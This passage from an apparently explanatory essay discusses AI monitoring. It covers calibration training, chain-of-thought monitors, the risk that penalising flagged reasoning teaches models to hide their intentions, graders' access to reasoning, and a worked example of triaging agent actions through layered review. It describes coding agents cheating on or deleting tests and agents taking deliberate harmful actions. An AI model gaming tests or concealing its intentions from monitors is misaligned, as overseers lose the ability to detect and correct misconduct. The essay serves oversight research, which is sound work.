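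On a scale where 1 is perfectly faithful, training with this bonus raised Llama-3.1-8B's score across ten tasks from 0.60 to 0.84, while the same training without it raised the score to 0.77. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with the bonus and fell to 0.51 without it. The models had trained on only 2,000 questions from one collection, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than the accuracy predictions of Yax and colleagues did.

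It may have carried over because the target was agreement among samples. A model that answers 398 every time matches that target when it reports complete confidence in 398, whether or not 398 is correct. The training also included smaller rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matched accuracy, but neither would reveal an error that the model makes consistently outside its training questions. Liu and colleagues say that better self-assessment is no substitute for verification.

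Developers have had to think about similar pressure on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a monitor access to a coding agent's reasoning and actions, and the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on the tests. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that research, thezvi argues that developers should never penalise the reasoning that a monitor flags. He reports that, under enough pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions, and the developer lost its means of discovering the misconduct.

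OpenAI's stated practice now follows this reasoning. In reinforcement learning guidelines published in September 2026, the company recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The graders can still penalise cheating, but if the model writes "I'll just delete the tests" in its chain of thought, they don't directly penalise that sentence, and a monitor can still read it.

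A company may not always have followed its stated practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how the separation failed at another company. Redwood adds that protecting this kind of monitoring had not been a priority because Anthropic did not rely much on it in its risk report.

Hiding the reasoning also leaves some pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers can change how the model reasons. Developers may add to this pressure without any grader, for instance by choosing the version of a model that raises fewer alarms. The effect may be modest on the evidence so far. OpenAI evaluated how well monitors can use chains of thought and found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to make chains of thought meaningfully less useful for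 monitoring.

A reaction in the final answer gets no such protection, because graders have to read the answer to score it. A reaction such as "Wait, I deleted the wrong folder" can remain in the reasoning while training removes it from the answer. A company that wants to use these reactions as a signal has more reason to look for them in the reasoning, and to keep graders from seeing the reactions it finds there.

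### Uses the premises allow

Triage needs only the first premise, provided the company does not reduce its other checks. Suppose the company can review 100 of the 1,000 hypothetical actions. If it picks them at random, it can expect to find about 2 harmful ones. If it reviews all 56 actions that raised an alarm and a random 44 of those that did not, it can expect to find between 7 and 8. The 44 also let the company estimate how many harmful actions the agent misses, but a sample that small will often contain none, so the estimate becomes useful only after many rounds.

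A reaction can also trigger a closer outside review. According to Business Today, OpenAI's system uses activation probes first, then models that examine reasoning and tool use, and then agents that read the full transcript. The agent's reaction could be another trigger for the second stage. The reviewer could then ask the agent questions and read how it reasons about them, since OpenAI found that follow-up questions made monitoring more effective.

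Suppose the outside reviewer confirms 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. Of the 56 alarms in this hypothetical example, 5 or 6 true ones and about 5 false ones would remain, so roughly half of the cases that reached a person would be real. But the reviewer would dismiss one or two harmful actions that the agent had flagged. It would also never receive the 13 harmful actions that raised no alarm, so the company would still need checks that don't depend on an alarm.

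Researchers can use reactions to track changes in the model itself. They could keep a fixed set of sound and defective outputs out of training, run each new version on it, and compare the detection and false-alarm rates. If both rates fell together, the model might just be reacting less often. If only the detection rate fell, the model would have become worse at distinguishing good work from bad. The set has to include the model's own mistakes, and someone has to replace them as the model changes. Ferrara has released his tests as software so that others can track models' reports in this way, checking them against the experimenter's interventions.

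The premises do not support letting the agent approve its own commands. In the invented example, a company that ran every command the agent did not question would run 13 of the 20 harmful ones, including all the deliberate ones. The company would also have a commercial reason to train the agent to interrupt less often. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. An agent's reaction could be an additional layer, but the company would still need a test, a permission limit or an outside reviewer for commands the agent does not question.
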